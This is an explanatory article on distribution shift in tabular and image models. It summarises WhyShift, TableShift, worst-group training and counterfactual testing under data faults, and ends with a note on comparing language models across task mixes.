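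The researchers knew what they had changed, so these results only check the method. The first row also shows a limitation, because its zero for the changed relation covers only young people. The training data have no older people for comparison. If the relation had also differed for older people, the method would have counted the loss under unfamiliar cases.

Cai and colleagues also examined why domain-adversarial training, which makes features hard to trace to their source, didn't help on satellite images from later years. They applied the decomposition to each network's features instead of the raw images. With ordinary training, differences in the features accounted for the whole loss of about 7.4 points. With adversarial training, they accounted for only 1.7 points, but a changed relation between features and labels added 5.3. Adversarial training had made the features more alike, but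 also less reliable for predicting the label.

### Where large drops come from

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the same decomposition to build a benchmark called WhyShift. They tested 22 methods on five datasets, three from Folktables and two about traffic, using more than 86,000 model configurations. The next table shows their seven main comparisons. The last column gives the share of the variation in the models' target accuracy explained by a linear fit on their training-domain accuracy.

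| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy | Due to changed relation | Fit of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
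| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Models that did better in the training domain usually did better in the target domain too when a change in the mix of inputs caused most of the drop in performance, but scores in the training domain were a poor guide to which model to choose when the relation between inputs and labels had changed.

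A changed relation between inputs and labels was the main cause in most of the 169 pairs of places where performance dropped by more than 8 points. The paper gives the share as 80% in its introduction and 87.2% in its results. Both figures cover only large drops, so they don't show how often the relation changes between two randomly chosen states.

Liu and colleagues looked for the people most affected by the shift from California to Puerto Rico. They weighted both datasets towards the shared distribution, fitted one model to each, then used a small decision tree to find where the models disagreed. The disagreement was largest among graduates in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so the researchers suspected language was the cause. The survey data included English proficiency, but the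 income task left it out. Adding it cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1 and helped all 22 methods.

The same feature made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota. Finding the feature also required labelled data from Puerto Rico and a good guess, so other teams can't count on a similar result.

Another experiment added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to 20,000 from California. Accuracy improved more when all 250 came from the group where the models disagreed than when they were a random sample. A few target labels also helped in choosing settings, especially for decision-tree methods and methods that train against a worst-case distribution. This is a cheap option for a team that can't afford enough labels to train a new model.

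### Fifteen tasks and a different conclusion

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks chosen because good models lost accuracy on them. The drop ranged from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

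The drop on the income task was small in TableShift and 10.3 points in WhyShift, but the two papers compared different populations. TableShift trained on most of the country and held out New England, whereas WhyShift trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico. The size of the drop therefore depends on which populations are compared, even when the task is nearly the same.

No method consistently beat ordinary ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between familiar and new domains, but mostly by doing worse on the familiar ones. Accuracy tended to drop more where the class frequencies had changed more, but methods designed for such changes didn't remove the drops and often lowered accuracy in both domains.

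TableShift also reported that accuracy in familiar and new domains rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, whereas WhyShift found no consistent relation. The results probably differ because TableShift's figure pools all 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to produce high scores in both domains whichever model is used. WhyShift compared models within one task and one pair of places, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

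### Training for the worst group

If every group is present in the training data but some are rare, developers can train the model to do well on the group where it performs worst. Group DRO, one of the methods tested on Camelyon17-WILDS, does this by minimising the largest average loss of any group. A simpler alternative is to sample equally from every group.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They distinguished four problems: a misleading correlation between a group and a label, rare groups, rare classes, and groups missing from training. They also split each network into the part that computes features and the final classifier, and balanced the training data for one part at a time. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the worst group, in percentage points,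 compared with ordinary training.

| Problem in the training data | Balanced data for features | Balanced data for classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare groups | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Missing groups | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier's training data helped a lot with misleading correlations and rare classes, but it did not help with groups missing from the data, because reweighting cannot supply examples of them.

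The gains on individual datasets could be large. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% with ordinary training to 74.7% with group DRO and 74.3% with simple balancing of the sample. In these runs the methods had no group labels and treated the classes as groups, so most of the improvement came from balancing sick and healthy patients.

Without group labels, developers also need another way to choose which version of a model to keep. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing based on the test groups. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15 points.

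Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. In a medical test, such a model may find more of the sick patients in a neglected group, but a smaller share of its positive results may be correct.

Worst-group training, like a worst-group score, gives no guarantee if P(Y∣X) changes within a group. In WhyShift, methods that train for a worst-case distribution did well on some shifts and badly on others. Methods for balancing groups or classes did about as well as plain XGBoost.

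### Population changes and faulty records

A company often has to judge a model before any new labels arrive. The inputs may have changed because the customers did, or because a software fault changed how the company records their data. In October 2026, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues proposed a method for cases where both happen at once, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

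One example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably leave. If the software instead fails to match some subscribers with their listening records and enters zeros, they look inactive but are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded inputs can be the same in both situations, but the chance that a subscriber with zero recorded activity will leave is very different.

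In a first experiment, the researchers used importance weighting on all the recorded inputs to estimate the model's F1 score. The average error was 0.01 when only behaviour had changed and 0.16 when only the records were faulty. The second error was larger than the 0.09 from assuming that the score hadn't changed.

Their own method uses older, labelled data and works as follows:

1. Identify the fault from the software's logs, such as the share of records it failed to match.
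2. Introduce the same fault into the labelled data.
3. Reweight the labelled cases to match the new population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

They tested this on 12 TableShift datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The population differences were real, but the researchers introduced the faults. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault removed some inputs.

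| What the estimate allows for | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Population only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Allowing for both was usually best for other faults and metrics too. One exception was the F1 score on loans with missing inputs, where assuming no change had the smallest error, at 2.90 points against 3.39.

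The method can also estimate which repair would help most by undoing one fault at a time in the altered data. In a 12-week simulation with the subscription data, a failure that affected many records mattered little, while correcting a mix-up of currency units would have helped far more. In the last week, repairing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

These tests assume that the company has correctly identified the fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as fewer of the faults were known. The method also assumes that people who match on the inputs used for reweighting still behave as before. In the eighth week of the simulation, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the method did not detect the fall. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. A change in an unrecorded factor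 would have had this effect, and the method could not have detected such a change without new labels.

### Two language models on new tasks

A population can also consist of tasks. Two language models may get the same score on a benchmark and still perform very differently on a company's own work, because the mix of tasks there differs from the benchmark's.

Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 60% on writing, and another scores the reverse. They tie on a test with equal amounts of both, but on a test that is four-fifths coding they score 84% and 66%.

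The grading may differ as well. Suppose the company grades work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, while the benchmark uses automatic checks. One model's work may pass the automatic checks but fall short of the company's standard. The company then couldn't attribute a gap between the models to the choice of tasks alone. Grading both models' benchmark answers by the company's standard would help to separate the effect of the grading from the effect of the tasks.
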